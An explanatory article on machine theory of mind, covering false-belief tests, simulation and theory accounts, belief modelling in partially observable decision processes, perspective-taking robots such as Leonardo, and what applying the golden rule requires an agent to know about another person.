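# Machine theory of mind: how machines model another's beliefs and goals, and whether that is enough for the golden rule

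## Background: theory of mind and agents that act on beliefs and goals

In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to an agent and to predict its behaviour from them. Machine theory of mind is the engineering of systems that do the same, working out what another agent sees, believes and wants. Engineers want this ability for practical reasons, since a robot that hands tools to a mechanic, for example, does better if it can anticipate the mechanic. The ability also matters for ethics. The golden rule is that people should treat others as they would want to be treated. To apply it, they have to imagine themselves in someone else's place, which nobody can do well without knowing something about that person. Below, the observer is the system that builds the model, and the actor is the agent it models.

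### From chimpanzees to the false-belief test

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" when they asked whether chimpanzees have one. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because someone who infers them can use them to make predictions. Their subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, watched short videotapes of a man in a cage struggling to reach bananas. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors were on the problem in which the man had to lift cement blocks out of a box before he could move it.

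Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah attributed to the man a wish for the bananas and knowledge of how to get them. They also considered another explanation, which they called empathy, in which Sarah may have put herself in the man's place and picked what she would do there. If so, her choices should not depend on who the man is. So they filmed the same problems with Keith, her favourite trainer, and with "Bill", an acquaintance she showed no affection for, and let her choose between a good outcome and a bad one, usually a mishap. In the first of these tests, she chose the good outcome for Keith eight times out of eight, and for Bill only twice out of eight.

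Premack and Woodruff counted this against the empathy reading. But it is weak evidence that Sarah models beliefs, since, as they noted, she may simply have picked what she would like to see happen to each man. Another test addressed knowledge more directly, with a woman and a four-year-old girl facing the same tasks. Sarah chose the correct solution equally often for both, and Premack and Woodruff realised afterwards that children of about that age can do all the tasks. None of these results required Sarah to think that the actor believed something Sarah herself did not. More than two decades later, Call (2001) still described the answer to the chimpanzee question as elusive.

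Daniel Dennett and other commentators on the 1978 paper saw that a better test would need a false belief. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, restate the argument with an example in which a hungry person walks in and there is chocolate in a basket. An observer can predict that she will look in the basket either by working out where she believes the chocolate is or just by knowing where it is. As long as her belief is true, both methods give the same prediction, so no experiment on her behaviour can show whether the observer used a model of her mind or a model of the world. The predictions differ only when she believes something the observer knows to be false.

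Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this into a test for children in 1983. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) introduced the two-doll version that became standard, the Sally-Anne test, in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. Two control questions check that the child knows where the marble really is and remembers where it was at the start. A child who answers both correctly but still points to the box has followed the story without taking Sally's belief into account.

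Of 27 typically developing children, who were about four and a half on average, 23 passed the test, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome. Only 4 of 20 autistic children passed, although their average mental age was higher. All the children answered the control questions correctly. The 16 autistic children who failed pointed to the marble's real location in both trials. The second trial used a new hiding place, which rules out guessing or a preference for one container. Baron-Cohen and colleagues also distinguished attributing a belief to someone from working out what that person sees from another position, which a child can do by spatial skill alone. This distinction is also relevant to robots.

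Bloom and German argue that a child can fail the false-belief test for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. Following the story takes attention, memory and language, and the child has to set aside what she knows to be true. Three-year-olds also fail when the question is about an out-of-date photograph rather than a belief. But when two-year-olds ask a parent for help getting a toy from a shelf, they name it and point to it more often if the parent was out of the room when someone put it there, so they track what others know in some way. Fifteen-month-olds look longer when an actor reaches somewhere that does not fit her false belief, though psychologists dispute what this means.

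Bloom and German conclude that failing a false-belief task is weak evidence that a child lacks a theory of mind, but passing is good evidence that the child has one. Passing is weaker evidence for a language model, which, unlike a child, may have read thousands of retellings of the Sally-Anne story. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) cites work by Tomer Ullman in which earlier models failed such tasks after trivial changes.

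### Theory or simulation

Psychologists and philosophers have two main accounts of how people predict what Sally will do. According to the first, usually called theory-theory, people reason from tacit general knowledge about how minds work. One law they might use, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives it, is that if someone wants an outcome and believes that an action will bring it about, then, other things equal, they will decide to take that action. Sally wants her marble and believes that looking in the basket will get it, so she will look there.

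Simulation theorists think people need no such law. The observer pretends to have Sally's beliefs and desires, uses its own decision-making process to decide what to do, and attributes that decision to Sally instead of acting on it. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compare the two accounts to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave. One is to calculate from aerodynamic theory, and the other is to build and test a model, which in mental simulation is the observer's own mind.

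Simulation is efficient, but it typically goes wrong when people fail to set aside their own mental states. Simulators start by assuming that the other person's mental states match their own, and adjust when they notice a difference. Adjusting takes effort because their own beliefs and preferences keep intruding. Simulation theorists therefore expect people to credit others with knowledge that only they have, and people often do. This supports simulation as a description of how humans understand each other, but it also gives engineers reason to be wary of copying it.

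Stich and Nichols object that people also make systematic errors that intrusion cannot explain, because predictions fail even when the predictor's machinery and pretend inputs seem right. Jane Heal, who defends simulation, limits it to reasoning, because predicting how a drug will affect someone's mood requires facts about the drug. Most of the field now accepts some mixture of simulation and theory, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind*, the open question is which processes use which method.

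Both accounts have engineering counterparts. On the theory side, an engineer writes down general assumptions about how agents choose, and the machine reasons from them. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe do this in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* with a principle of rationality, roughly that agents plan sensibly towards their goals. They describe their framework as an intuitive theory of how agents behave. On the simulation side, the machine runs its own decision procedure on pretend input that it derives from watching the other agent. *Towards A Theory-Of-Mind-Inspired Generic Decision-Making Framework* (2014) outlines this approach. Cuzzolin recommends starting with simulation when a machine meets an agent it has no evidence about.

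Simulation assumes that the simulator and the person it simulates are alike, which is doubtful when the simulator is a machine. Dennett argued that if he imagined being a suspension bridge in the wind, he would be drawing only on his knowledge of physics, so the "simulation" would really be theory. Heal and Alvin Goldman replied that people can simulate people because people are alike. *Transferring Adaptive Theory of Mind to social robots* (2019) identifies two ways simulation can fail when the simulator differs from the other: it may attribute states to the other that only the simulator has, or omit states that only the other has. For example, a robot that does not tire will underestimate how hard a long walk is for a person unless someone tells it about tiredness.

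### States, rewards and beliefs in a small grid

Any machine that models another's mind needs a description of an agent that makes choices. Most researchers borrow one from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn to act in ways that bring reward. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* that the principles of reinforcement learning resemble what people already assume about each other.

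An agent stands in the middle of the bottom row of a grid three cells high and five wide. An apple lies in the top-left corner and a pear in the bottom-right. The agent can step up, down, left or right, and the episode ends when it reaches either fruit.

The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here means the positions of the agent and the two fruits. Reward is a number stating how good an outcome is for the agent: say 10 for the apple, 7 for the pear and −1 for each step. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The action value, or Q-value, is the total future reward the agent can expect after taking a given action in a given state. In general,

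Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′),

where R is the immediate reward, P is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, the sum covers all possible next states, and the maximum picks the best action a′ from there. (Many models also discount later rewards a little. The example ignores this.) This setup is a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there.

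If the agent can see the whole grid, it can work out the value of going for each fruit. The apple is four steps away and yields 10 − 4 = 6. The pear is two steps away and yields 7 − 2 = 5. Stepping left or up therefore has an action value of 6 and stepping right has a value of 5, so the agent goes for the apple.

Now suppose the agent sees only its own cell and the cells touching it, including diagonally. From its starting cell, it can see neither fruit. It knows that one corner holds the apple and the other the pear, but not which is which. Its choice therefore depends on its belief as well as on the state. We can represent that belief with a single number b, the probability the agent assigns to the apple being at the top left.

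One step right brings the bottom-right corner into view. If the pear is there, the agent does best to take it, for a total of 5, because the apple is by then five steps away. If the apple is there, the total is 8. Stepping right is therefore worth 5b + 8(1 − b), or 8 − 3b. The top-left corner comes into view only after two steps towards it. Going that way gives a total of 6 if the apple is there and 4 if the agent has to turn back, so it is worth 4 + 2b. Stepping right is better when b is below 0.8, so an agent that prefers apples will walk away from an apple in the top-left corner if it is less than 80% sure the apple is there.

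A model of this kind is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought POMDPs from operations research into AI planning. A POMDP adds to the earlier ingredients a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. The agent's belief is a probability for every possible state. After taking action a and observing o, the agent revises belief b into a new belief b′:

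b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s).

To update its belief, the agent works out where its action has probably led, then gives more weight to the states in which its observation was likely. The new belief summarizes everything useful in the agent's past, so the agent can plan from it without consulting its history. This approach takes a great deal of computation, a difficulty that *Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes* addresses.

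Sally is confident in her false belief because her model of the room leaves out the possibility that Anne will move the marble. If she had allowed for someone moving it, she would have come back unsure where it was. Mao and colleagues describe several grid versions of her story. In one, the agent has to pass through a particular cell on its way to the object it prefers, the experimenters swap that object's location, and the observer has to predict where the agent will go next.

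### The observer's problem

The calculation so far goes from beliefs and rewards to behaviour. An observer has to work in the other direction, inferring beliefs and rewards from the walk alone. Leslie (2000) calls this the fundamental problem of theory of mind: how can a child learn about mental states when nobody can see, hear or feel them?

Suppose the agent in the grid takes two steps right and picks up the pear. Each of these agents would do exactly that:

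| Value of apple | Value of pear | Belief at the start | Reason for going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | Knows where both fruits are | Likes pears better |
| 10 | 9 | Knows where both fruits are | Likes apples better, but not enough to walk two extra steps |
| 10 | 7 | Thinks either layout equally likely | Checks the nearer corner, then finds the apple too far away |
| 10 | 7 | Is wrongly sure the apple is at the bottom right | Goes for the apple, finds the pear and settles for it |

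An observer that concludes "this agent likes pears best" is right about one of the four. If it then brings the agent a pear as a kindness, it brings the wrong fruit in the other three cases.

Watching the agents in more situations helps an observer tell them apart. If both fruits are in plain view at equal distances, the first agent takes the pear while the other three take the apple. But some ambiguities remain however long the observer watches. If every reward and every step cost is doubled, an agent that always takes the best action will behave exactly as before, so an observer cannot tell from its behaviour how much the fruit matters to it in absolute terms. Even so, infants and adults readily infer goals from incomplete or ambiguous behaviour, and Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe start from this fact in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*.

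Engineers approach the problem in three main ways. In visual perspective-taking, a robot uses the geometry of a scene to compute what another agent can see. In inverse planning, the observer starts with a model of how agents plan and uses Bayes' rule to infer the mental states behind an agent's actions. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) uses this method to infer beliefs, desires and percepts together from an actor's movements. The third approach trains a neural network, such as ToMnet from *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), on the behavior of many agents so that it can predict the behavior of a new one.

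## What the golden rule requires one to know about another

Taken literally, the familiar wording of the golden rule, "do unto others as you would have them do unto you", requires people to know only what they themselves want, because it does not mention what the other person is like. The same is true of the negative form, which appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule* as the silver rule: do nothing to others that you would not want done to you.

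To illustrate the problem, the American philosopher Harry Gensler tells a story about a monkey who pulls a fish out of the water because the monkey would hate to be stuck there. In *Ethics and the Golden Rule* (2013), Gensler defends a different wording: "Treat others only as you consent to being treated in the same situation." The "same situation" includes the other's likes and dislikes, according to *Understanding the Golden Rule*, an online course adapted from the book. The monkey therefore has to imagine being a fish. The earliest example of this idea in Gensler's history of the rule, which Mofid reprints, comes from Francis of Assisi in about 1220.

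Gensler regards the rule as a test of consistency. A person fails it by doing something to another while being unwilling to have the same thing done to them in the same situation. In 1963 President Kennedy used the rule this way, asking white Americans to imagine being black and being told that they could not vote or eat in most public restaurants. He was sure they would not be content with that, yet they treated others this way. His listeners needed to know very little about any particular black American to follow the argument, because almost anyone would resent such treatment. Most everyday uses of the rule require knowing more about the individual.

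### Gensler's four steps

Gensler divides applying the golden rule into four steps: know, imagine, test and act. The first is to find out how a proposed act would affect another person, the recipient. McCullough (2019), in *The Golden Rule*, describes this as taking the time to learn what will help or harm a specific person. The second is to imagine, vividly and accurately, being in the recipient's exact place when the act happens. The third is to ask a question that *Living the Golden Rule/Applied Ethics* puts in the present tense: am I willing, now, for this to happen to me if I were ever in that situation? The fourth is to act only in ways that pass this test.

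The first two steps require a model of the recipient. A host who does not know that a guest is allergic to nuts can sincerely be willing to eat the walnut cake in the guest's place, and will make the guest ill by serving it. The test adds no facts about the recipient. It concerns the agent's own attitude to the case that the first two steps describe, so it can be no more reliable than that description.

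The word "now" matters when the recipient wants something the agent thinks they should not have. For example, a judge who imagined being a convicted murderer and simply adopted his wish to go free would have to release him. Under Gensler's test, she includes his wishes in the situation she imagines, but she asks what she now consents to having done to her if she were a murderer, and she can consent to prison. As McCullough points out, she also has obligations to law-abiding people who do not want murderers to go free.

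### Whose tastes count?

The best-known objection to the golden rule is George Bernard Shaw's. He advised people not to do unto others as they would have others do unto them, because "their tastes may not be the same". *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) calls this the Cherry Pie Problem. In its example, you love cherry pie and are planning a party for someone who loathes it and would rather have chocolate cake. If you serve what you would want to be served, your guest gets cherry pie.

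The answer depends on whose wants you have when you imagine being in my place. In own-standards reversal, you keep your own wants, so you will serve cherry pie. In other-standards reversal, you take on my wants as well as my circumstances, so you will serve chocolate cake. Gensler's same-situation clause calls for other-standards reversal.

Own-standards reversal can still work when people have tastes or values in common. In *What Is Wrong with the Golden Rule?*, Tapper notes that Shaw's objection would fail if people's tastes were all the same, and that it could succeed completely only if people had no values in common. Kennedy's appeal would have worked on either reading. Own-standards reversal does worst when the two parties are very different, as the monkey and the fish are, and the agent gets no warning of this because it never considers what the recipient wants.

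Other-standards reversal avoids this mistake, but the agent has to know the recipient's standards. Schwitzgebel thinks the method is also needlessly hard. Giving people the dessert they prefer is simpler than working out what you would prefer if you had their preferences. You would have to decide which of your desires, beliefs and personality traits to change and which to keep, and then guess how the resulting person would react. In extreme cases, such as what treat you would want if you were a prize-winning show poodle, there may be no fact to discover. Schwitzgebel advises finding out what such dogs tend to like.

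The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly concludes that if I occupy your perspective completely, the rule becomes "treat others the way they'd wish", and I can best learn what you wish by asking you. If I can't ask, predicting from what you have liked before, perhaps with help from one of your friends, is likely to work better than imagination.

These are good objections to the act of imagining, but they do not reduce how much the agent has to know. A host who skips the thought experiment still has to find out about the chocolate cake. The judge's case also shows that "give people what they want" cannot fully replace the rule.

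### Hare's argument from knowledge to preference

The British philosopher R. M. Hare thought that other-standards reversal could settle far more than which dessert to choose. He based his argument on two features he found in the word "ought". First, "ought" is prescriptive, so people who sincerely say an act ought to happen want it to happen. Second, it is universal, so they must say the same about any exactly similar situation, whichever role they occupy in it.

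The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives Hare's early example from *Freedom and Reason* (1963). A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. B may simply decide to have A locked up. But if B says "I ought to have A locked up", B is committed to C's locking B up too, which B is unlikely to accept.

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare added a claim about what it takes to know another person's preferences. Rabinowicz (2009) states it as a principle in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*: if I fully know what I would prefer in a hypothetical case, I must now have a preference about that case with the same direction and strength. The philosopher Allan Gibbard named this principle Conditional Reflection. In the hypothetical case here, I have the other person's body, character, beliefs and desires as well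 as their circumstances.

In Hare's example, a motorist wants to move someone's bicycle to make room for a car, and the cyclist mildly dislikes the idea. Once the motorist fully grasps this, the motorist has an equally mild preference against having the bicycle moved if their places were reversed. The conflict is now between two of the motorist's own preferences, and the motorist can settle it like any other conflict of that kind. The wish to park is stronger, so the motorist may move the bicycle.

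Hare argues that knowledge brings a preference with it because "I" is partly a prescriptive word. If I think of the person in the imagined situation as me, I am already taking that person's side. If I say "that would be me in pain, and I don't mind at all", Hare would conclude that I have not really understood that it would be me.

Rabinowicz raises what seems the most serious doubt about whether a good enough model of others will make an agent considerate. I can know that I would want to cause pain if I were a sadist, yet not now want to get my way in that case, because I think the sadist's wish is corrupt. So one can know a preference fully without endorsing it. Rabinowicz suggests qualifying the principle, and perhaps treating it as a requirement of rationality rather than a truth about the meaning of "I". On that weaker reading, an agent could model someone's wishes perfectly and still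 have no matching preference, though it would be irrational.

Rabinowicz uses a numerical example to show another gap, later in the argument. A lecturer would like to cycle to the office, with a strength of +4. Two students waiting there would rather the lecturer drove, with strengths of −3 and −2. Hare wanted his argument to support preference utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences taken together. On that view the lecturer should drive, because the preferences about cycling add up to 4 − 3 − 2 = −1.

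After imagining both students' places, the lecturer has all three preferences, but they are about three different situations. Cycling satisfies the preference about the real situation and frustrates neither of the others, since the lecturer is not either student, so the preferences don't need to be balanced. Hare's method was to extend one preference to all the situations and see whether it survives. With one student, this gives the utilitarian answer, because the wish to cycle has strength 4 and the student's opposing preference has strength 3. With two, the wish to cycle is compared with the opposing preferences one at a time and outweighs each, first the 3 and then the 2, although together they outweigh it.

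Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg proposed a repair in which the lecturer looks for a single preference to hold about all three situations, changing the original ones as little as possible. If "as little as possible" refers to the straight-line distance between (4, −3, −2) and (x, x, x), the answer is the average, −1/3, and the lecturer drives. But other measures of distance give other answers. With preferences of 6, 0 and −3, straight-line distance gives the average, 1, whereas minimising the total size of the changes gives 0. Rabinowicz no longer thinks the repair is fully satisfactory.

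Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, keeps only a restricted version of the argument, which constrains moral judgements but does not by itself establish utilitarianism. Every version that uses numbers also assumes that one person's 4 and another's 3 are on the same scale. Hare more or less took this for granted, but Rabinowicz calls it highly contentious.

### Knowing is not yet caring

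Even if Hare is right that full knowledge of another person brings a matching preference, that preference is about an imaginary case, and it affects what I do only if I am trying to reach a moral judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare's theory lets anyone escape the constraints of morality by declining to make moral judgements.

Tapper makes the same complaint about the golden rule itself. A selfish person wants very much to be treated well, but Tapper sees no way that thinking about this wish could lead that person to want to treat others well. Tapper also thinks that benevolent people do not need the rule, because they can see when someone needs help. Derek Parfit took the opposite view, that imagining ourselves in other people's positions may be psychologically the most effective way of making us more impartial. Tapper replies that the rule, as usually worded,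 directs people to their own wishes and does not require them to imagine anyone else's position.

Understanding what someone believes and wants is separate from wanting to treat them well. A confidence trickster needs to know what the victim believes and wants in order to deceive them. Sarah the chimpanzee presumably understood Bill's problems as well as Keith's, but she mostly chose bad outcomes for Bill.

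### Extending concern outward

Schwitzgebel doubts that care for others has to start from the self. His alternative comes from Mengzi, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE. Mengzi wrote that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion, and he did not suggest that they would first imagine being the child. He also advised Xuan of Qi, a brutal king who had once spared an ox from sacrifice because he could not bear its frightened look. Mengzi told the king that if he could feel for an ox, he could care for his people, and that he should extend his kindness to them.

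Schwitzgebel contrasts golden-rule thinking with what he calls Mengzian extension. In golden-rule thinking, I work out how I would want to be treated in your situation and treat you that way. In Mengzian extension, I start with something I want for a person I already care about, notice that you are similar to that person in the relevant ways, and come to want the same for you.

Schwitzgebel thinks extension is easier than golden-rule thinking. He cites the psychologist Martin Hoffman's estimate that children are around six to nine before they can correctly anticipate what others would feel in hypothetical situations unlike their own. He also finds it a bit self-centred to always start from oneself when thinking about others. Extension can also correct people who neglect themselves. If you would want your father to take a vacation, you can conclude that you may deserve one too. Golden-rule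 thinking gives the wrong answer here, because if you would refuse the vacation, it seems your father should go without one as well.

There is a little evidence on which approach moves people more. Schwitzgebel and his collaborators tested ninety arguments for giving to charity on online participants, who could then donate from a possible $10 bonus. The average donation was $3.29 after the eight arguments that used perspective-taking thought experiments and $3.43 after the rest, which is no sign of an effect. It was $3.86 after the six arguments that used Mengzian extension and $3.38 after the rest. But the researchers had not planned this second comparison, it rests on only six arguments, and each of those contained other things that might have persuaded people. Schwitzgebel knows of no direct test.

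All of this concerns motive, and an agent who uses extension still needs to know enough about the recipient to judge whether the recipient is similar in the ways that matter. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, a child reasons that because her four-year-old sister loves the board game Clue, other four-year-old girls probably would too. He warns that such inferences are risky. Extension often gives a better first guess, though, since a sister is likely to be a better guide to other girls her age than an adult brother is. Schwitzgebel says the two approaches can complement each other, and someone could take the motive from Mengzi and use Gensler's test to check for double standards.

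### Five things to know about the recipient

A household robot is about to put a resident's reading glasses in a drawer while she is out of the room. Suppose its designers reward it for clear surfaces. By own-standards reversal it would go ahead, since a robot that has no use for glasses would lose nothing in her place. To apply the rule with her standards, it has to know five things:

1. What she perceives. From the next room she cannot see the robot open the drawer, and when she comes back she will not be able to see the glasses inside it. If she were watching, she could object, or at least remember where they went.
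2. What she believes. She left the glasses on the table and will look for them there, as Sally looked in her basket. If she always keeps them in that drawer and had merely forgotten to put them back, the same act would help her find them.
3. What she wants. She may be coming straight back to her book. Or she may have guests on the way and want the table clear.
4. How the act would be for her. Searching a room without the glasses one needs to see clearly is a nuisance for most people, but it could frighten someone who is worried about losing her memory.
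5. How strongly she cares, on a scale comparable with one's own. The robot has some reason to tidy up, and it needs to know whether her reason for leaving the glasses out is stronger.

The first three belong to Gensler's first step, because what the act does to her depends on what she notices, what she expects and what she is trying to do. The fourth belongs to the second step, imagining the act from her side. The fifth comes from Hare's weighing, which can compare a 3 with a 4 only if both are in the same units. A mistake about what she believes can also lead to a mistake about what she wants, as with the agent in the grid that walked away from its favourite fruit.

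Knowing these five things does not give one a motive to help. A prankster who knew all of them might put the glasses in the drawer because she would look in the wrong place. The robot's designers have to give it a reason to count her interests as well as a way to find out what they are. Some of the algorithms that swap an agent's place with another's are attempts to provide that reason.

Asking her would often be the easiest way for the robot to learn what she wants, but she is out of the room, and calling out to her about every object on the table would soon become a nuisance. Before it asks, the robot has to work out that the glasses are worth asking about and that the old newspaper beside them probably is not.

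## Working out what another can see

A robot needs to know five things about a recipient, and what she perceives is the easiest to compute. It depends mostly on where she is, which way she is looking and what blocks her view, so a robot can work it out with cameras and some trigonometry. If it also remembers what each person has seen, it has the beginnings of a model of their beliefs.

Psychologists divide visual perspective-taking into two levels. Level 1 is working out whether another person can see a thing, and level 2 is working out how it looks to her. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (Prunty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division for locations. Judging whether a thing is in front of someone or behind her is level 1, because it only requires following her line of sight. Judging whether it is on her left or right is level 2, unless she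 is facing the same way as the observer.

Children master level 1 first. Adults make level 1 judgements quickly and spontaneously. Their level 2 judgements take longer the further the other person's viewpoint is turned from their own, as if they had to rotate the scene in their heads. Ordinary requests often call for both. Someone who asks for "the jar on the left" must mean a jar she can see, and if she is standing opposite the listener, her left is the listener's right.

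### The geometry of a line of sight

Suppose a robot stands at (0, 0) on a floor plan marked in metres, facing along the x-axis towards a person at (4, 0), who is facing the robot. A cup stands at (2, 1). A screen runs along the line x = 3, from y = 0 to y = 2.

The robot first estimates where the person is and which way she is looking, often using the direction of her head as a stand-in for her gaze. It then moves the scene into her frame of reference. For a person at (p, q) who faces at an angle θ from the x-axis, a point (x, y) lies at

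forward = (x − p) cos θ + (y − q) sin θ

left = −(x − p) sin θ + (y − q) cos θ.

She faces back along the axis, so θ is 180°, cos θ is −1 and sin θ is 0. The formulas give 2 metres in front of her and −1 metre to her left, so the cup is 1 metre to her right. For the robot, θ is 0°, so the cup is 2 metres in front of it and 1 metre to its left.

Next, the robot checks whether the cup is in her field of view. The cup is arctan(1/2), or 26.6 degrees, off her line of sight, well inside a field that extends, say, 60 degrees to each side. Then the robot checks whether anything blocks her view. The straight line from her eyes to the cup crosses x = 3 at y = 0.5, and the screen covers that point, so she cannot see the cup. If she asks for "the cup", she probably means a different one. To tell her about this one, the robot should say that it is on her right, behind the screen.

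Small tracking errors can change the level 1 answer. Here she would have to step more than a metre to her left to see past the end of the screen, so a small error would not change the answer. But if the cup stood at (2, 0.1), an error of more than ten centimetres would.

For three-dimensional scenes, *Towards Embodied Cognition in Robots via Spatially Grounded Synthetic Worlds* (Currie, Migno and colleagues, 2025) describes the general calculation using matrices that each hold a pose, meaning a position and an orientation. The robot estimates the poses of the object and the person relative to its camera, then combines the two to get the object's pose relative to the person.

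A screen may also hide only part of an object. To measure this, Ros, Sisbot and colleagues (2010), in *Solving Ambiguities with Perspective Taking*, compute two images from the person's viewpoint, one of the object alone and one of the whole scene. The visibility ratio is the share of the object that still shows in the second image, and the robot treats the object as visible if this ratio is above a threshold.

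To get from what she can see at one moment to what she believes, the robot keeps a separate record of the world for her and updates it only with what she could have seen. Suppose she watched someone put the cup at (2, 1) before the screen went up, and the robot later moves it to (1, 1), which the screen also hides from her. The robot updates its own record but not hers, which still has the cup at (2, 1). It now represents her as having a false belief like Sally's, without needing a special rule about beliefs.

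### Robots that take a person's viewpoint

Early researchers tried to follow the course of child development. Scassellati's *Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot*, presented in 2000 and published as a journal paper in 2002, describes a design based on two accounts of that development. Leslie distinguishes objects, which obey mechanics, from agents, which have goals and beliefs. In Baron-Cohen's model, children first detect goals and eyes, then share attention with others, and finally attribute beliefs.

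When Scassellati first presented the design, Cog, a humanoid robot torso at MIT, could do the earliest of these things. It picked out patches of skin colour or movement, checked them against a template of the light and dark regions of a face, and turned its cameras to get a close-up of the eyes. It did not yet follow someone's gaze to an object or attribute beliefs to anyone. The plan was for gaze following to develop in the same order as in infants, who look to the correct side at six months, stop at the first interesting object along the line of gaze at nine months, and find the right object at twelve months.

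A group at the US Naval Research Laboratory analysed about 4,000 utterances by two astronauts and a ground controller who were training for a space station assembly task (Schultz, 2007, *Using Computational Cognitive Models to Improve Human-Robot Interaction*). The speakers changed their frame of reference about every other utterance. About a quarter of the time, the astronauts had to take someone else's perspective or make someone else take theirs.

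Schultz gives the example of an astronaut who says "Pass me the wrench" to a robot that can see two wrenches, one of which is hidden from the astronaut. People in similar situations tend to pass the wrench they know the other person can see. Trafton, Cassimatis and colleagues built a working robot that solved a series of perspective-taking problems (*Enabling effective human-robot interaction using perspective-taking in robots*, 2005). It ran on Polyscheme, a software architecture that the group used to model mental simulation.

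People seem to like robots that take their perspective. The two studies in *Perspective-Taking With Robots* (2005) found that when a request was ambiguous to the robot, people preferred it either to ask for clarification or to take their perspective and act accordingly. Perspective-taking can also save time. In a user study in *The impact of adding perspective-taking to spatial referencing during human–robot interaction*, participants found objects faster when the descriptions were from their own viewpoint.

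Ros and colleagues programmed a humanoid robot, HRP-2, to combine perspective-taking with asking questions. When a person asks it for "the ball", it lists the balls she might mean and drops any she cannot see, which two-year-olds can also do. If several remain, it looks for a feature that distinguishes them all, such as colour or which side of her they are on, and asks her about it. The method worked in six simulated scenarios, and in the two of these that the researchers also tried on the real robot. A household robot that cannot ask about every object on the table could use the same approach, but it would have a harder job than HRP-2, which had a complete model of its surroundings, markers on the objects, and a motion-capture system tracking the person.

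The fullest demonstration is Leonardo, a social robot at MIT. *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots* (Breazeal, Gray and Berlin, 2009) describes how Leonardo builds its own beliefs by grouping observations into objects and storing each object's history. The robot runs a separate copy of this system for each person. Before passing observations to that copy, it converts them to the person's frame of reference and removes anything that is hidden behind something else or outside a cone around the direction the person's head is facing.

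Breazeal and colleagues tested Leonardo on live versions of the Sally-Anne test. A partner watches an experimenter lock cookies in one box and chips in another, and in most versions leaves the room while the experimenter swaps them. The partner then tries to open a box. The subject has matching food to hand and can help by providing the right kind, which means working out what the partner thinks is in the box. Twenty people did the same tasks, with these results:

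| Situation | Gave the right food | Gave the wrong food |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody swaps the food | 16 | 2 |
| The partner misses the swap | 14 | 3 |
| The partner misses the swap and is opening a third box, which holds a key | 13 | 0 |
| Two partners: the one who missed the swap | 14 | 0 |
| Two partners: the one who saw the swap | 13 | 4 |

Most of the others gestured or did nothing. In the task with two partners, both reached for the same box, but one wanted cookies and the other chips. Leonardo used a remote control to open a box of the matching food, and it made the right choice in all five situations.

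Some participants said they had trouble remembering where everything was and who had seen what. Leonardo stores all of this, and ten motion-capture cameras tracked reflective markers on the people and objects, so the result does not mean that Leonardo is better than people at understanding others. The experiment does show that once a robot has reliable perception and memory, filtering by viewpoint is enough to pass tests of this kind.

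Breazeal and colleagues also showed that considering a teacher's viewpoint can help a robot work out what the teacher is trying to teach. In one lesson, a teacher put pegs into the holes of all the blocks except a blue one, which a barrier hid from the teacher. A simulated Leonardo favoured the rule "fill every hole" with perspective-taking switched on and "fill all but blue" with it switched off. Of 20 people who watched a live teacher, 6 followed a rule that fitted the teacher's view and 1 followed a rule that ignored it. Of 21 who saw only pictures of the result, 1 followed a rule that fitted the teacher's view and 12 followed a rule that ignored it.

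Another lesson needed level 2. The teacher spelled "LiT" in blocks to read correctly from the teacher's side. Of the 20 people with a live teacher, 14 turned the word around to read correctly from their own side, and none of the 21 with pictures did. In every condition, the robot chose the rule most popular among people. But the match is weak evidence in the peg lesson, because 13 of the 20 people with a live teacher followed other rules, with little agreement among them.

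For the golden rule, this method's weak point is what it counts as seeing. Leonardo adds to a person's record whatever is inside the cone and in the open, but people overlook things in plain view and learn about things they have not seen. The resident whose glasses the robot puts away might be in the next room and hear the drawer close. Without her glasses, she may be unable to read a note on the table even if she has a clear line of sight to it. An observer can correct some of these mistakes by inferring what a person saw from how she moves, but this requires a model of her plans as well as of the room.

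### Learning the shift of viewpoint

Later robots also kept a separate record for each person, but did more reasoning with it. *Latent Perspective-Taking via a Schrödinger Bridge in Influence-Augmented Local Models* (Alcedo, Lima and Alami, 2026) cites several examples, including a 2014 framework by Grégoire Milliez and colleagues for managing beliefs and a 2021 planner by Thomas Bolander and colleagues that uses a logic of knowledge to help a robot collaborate with people. Engineers can inspect and verify such systems, but the systems break easily in settings their designers did not foresee, and exact reasoning about what a person thinks the robot thinks quickly takes too much computation.

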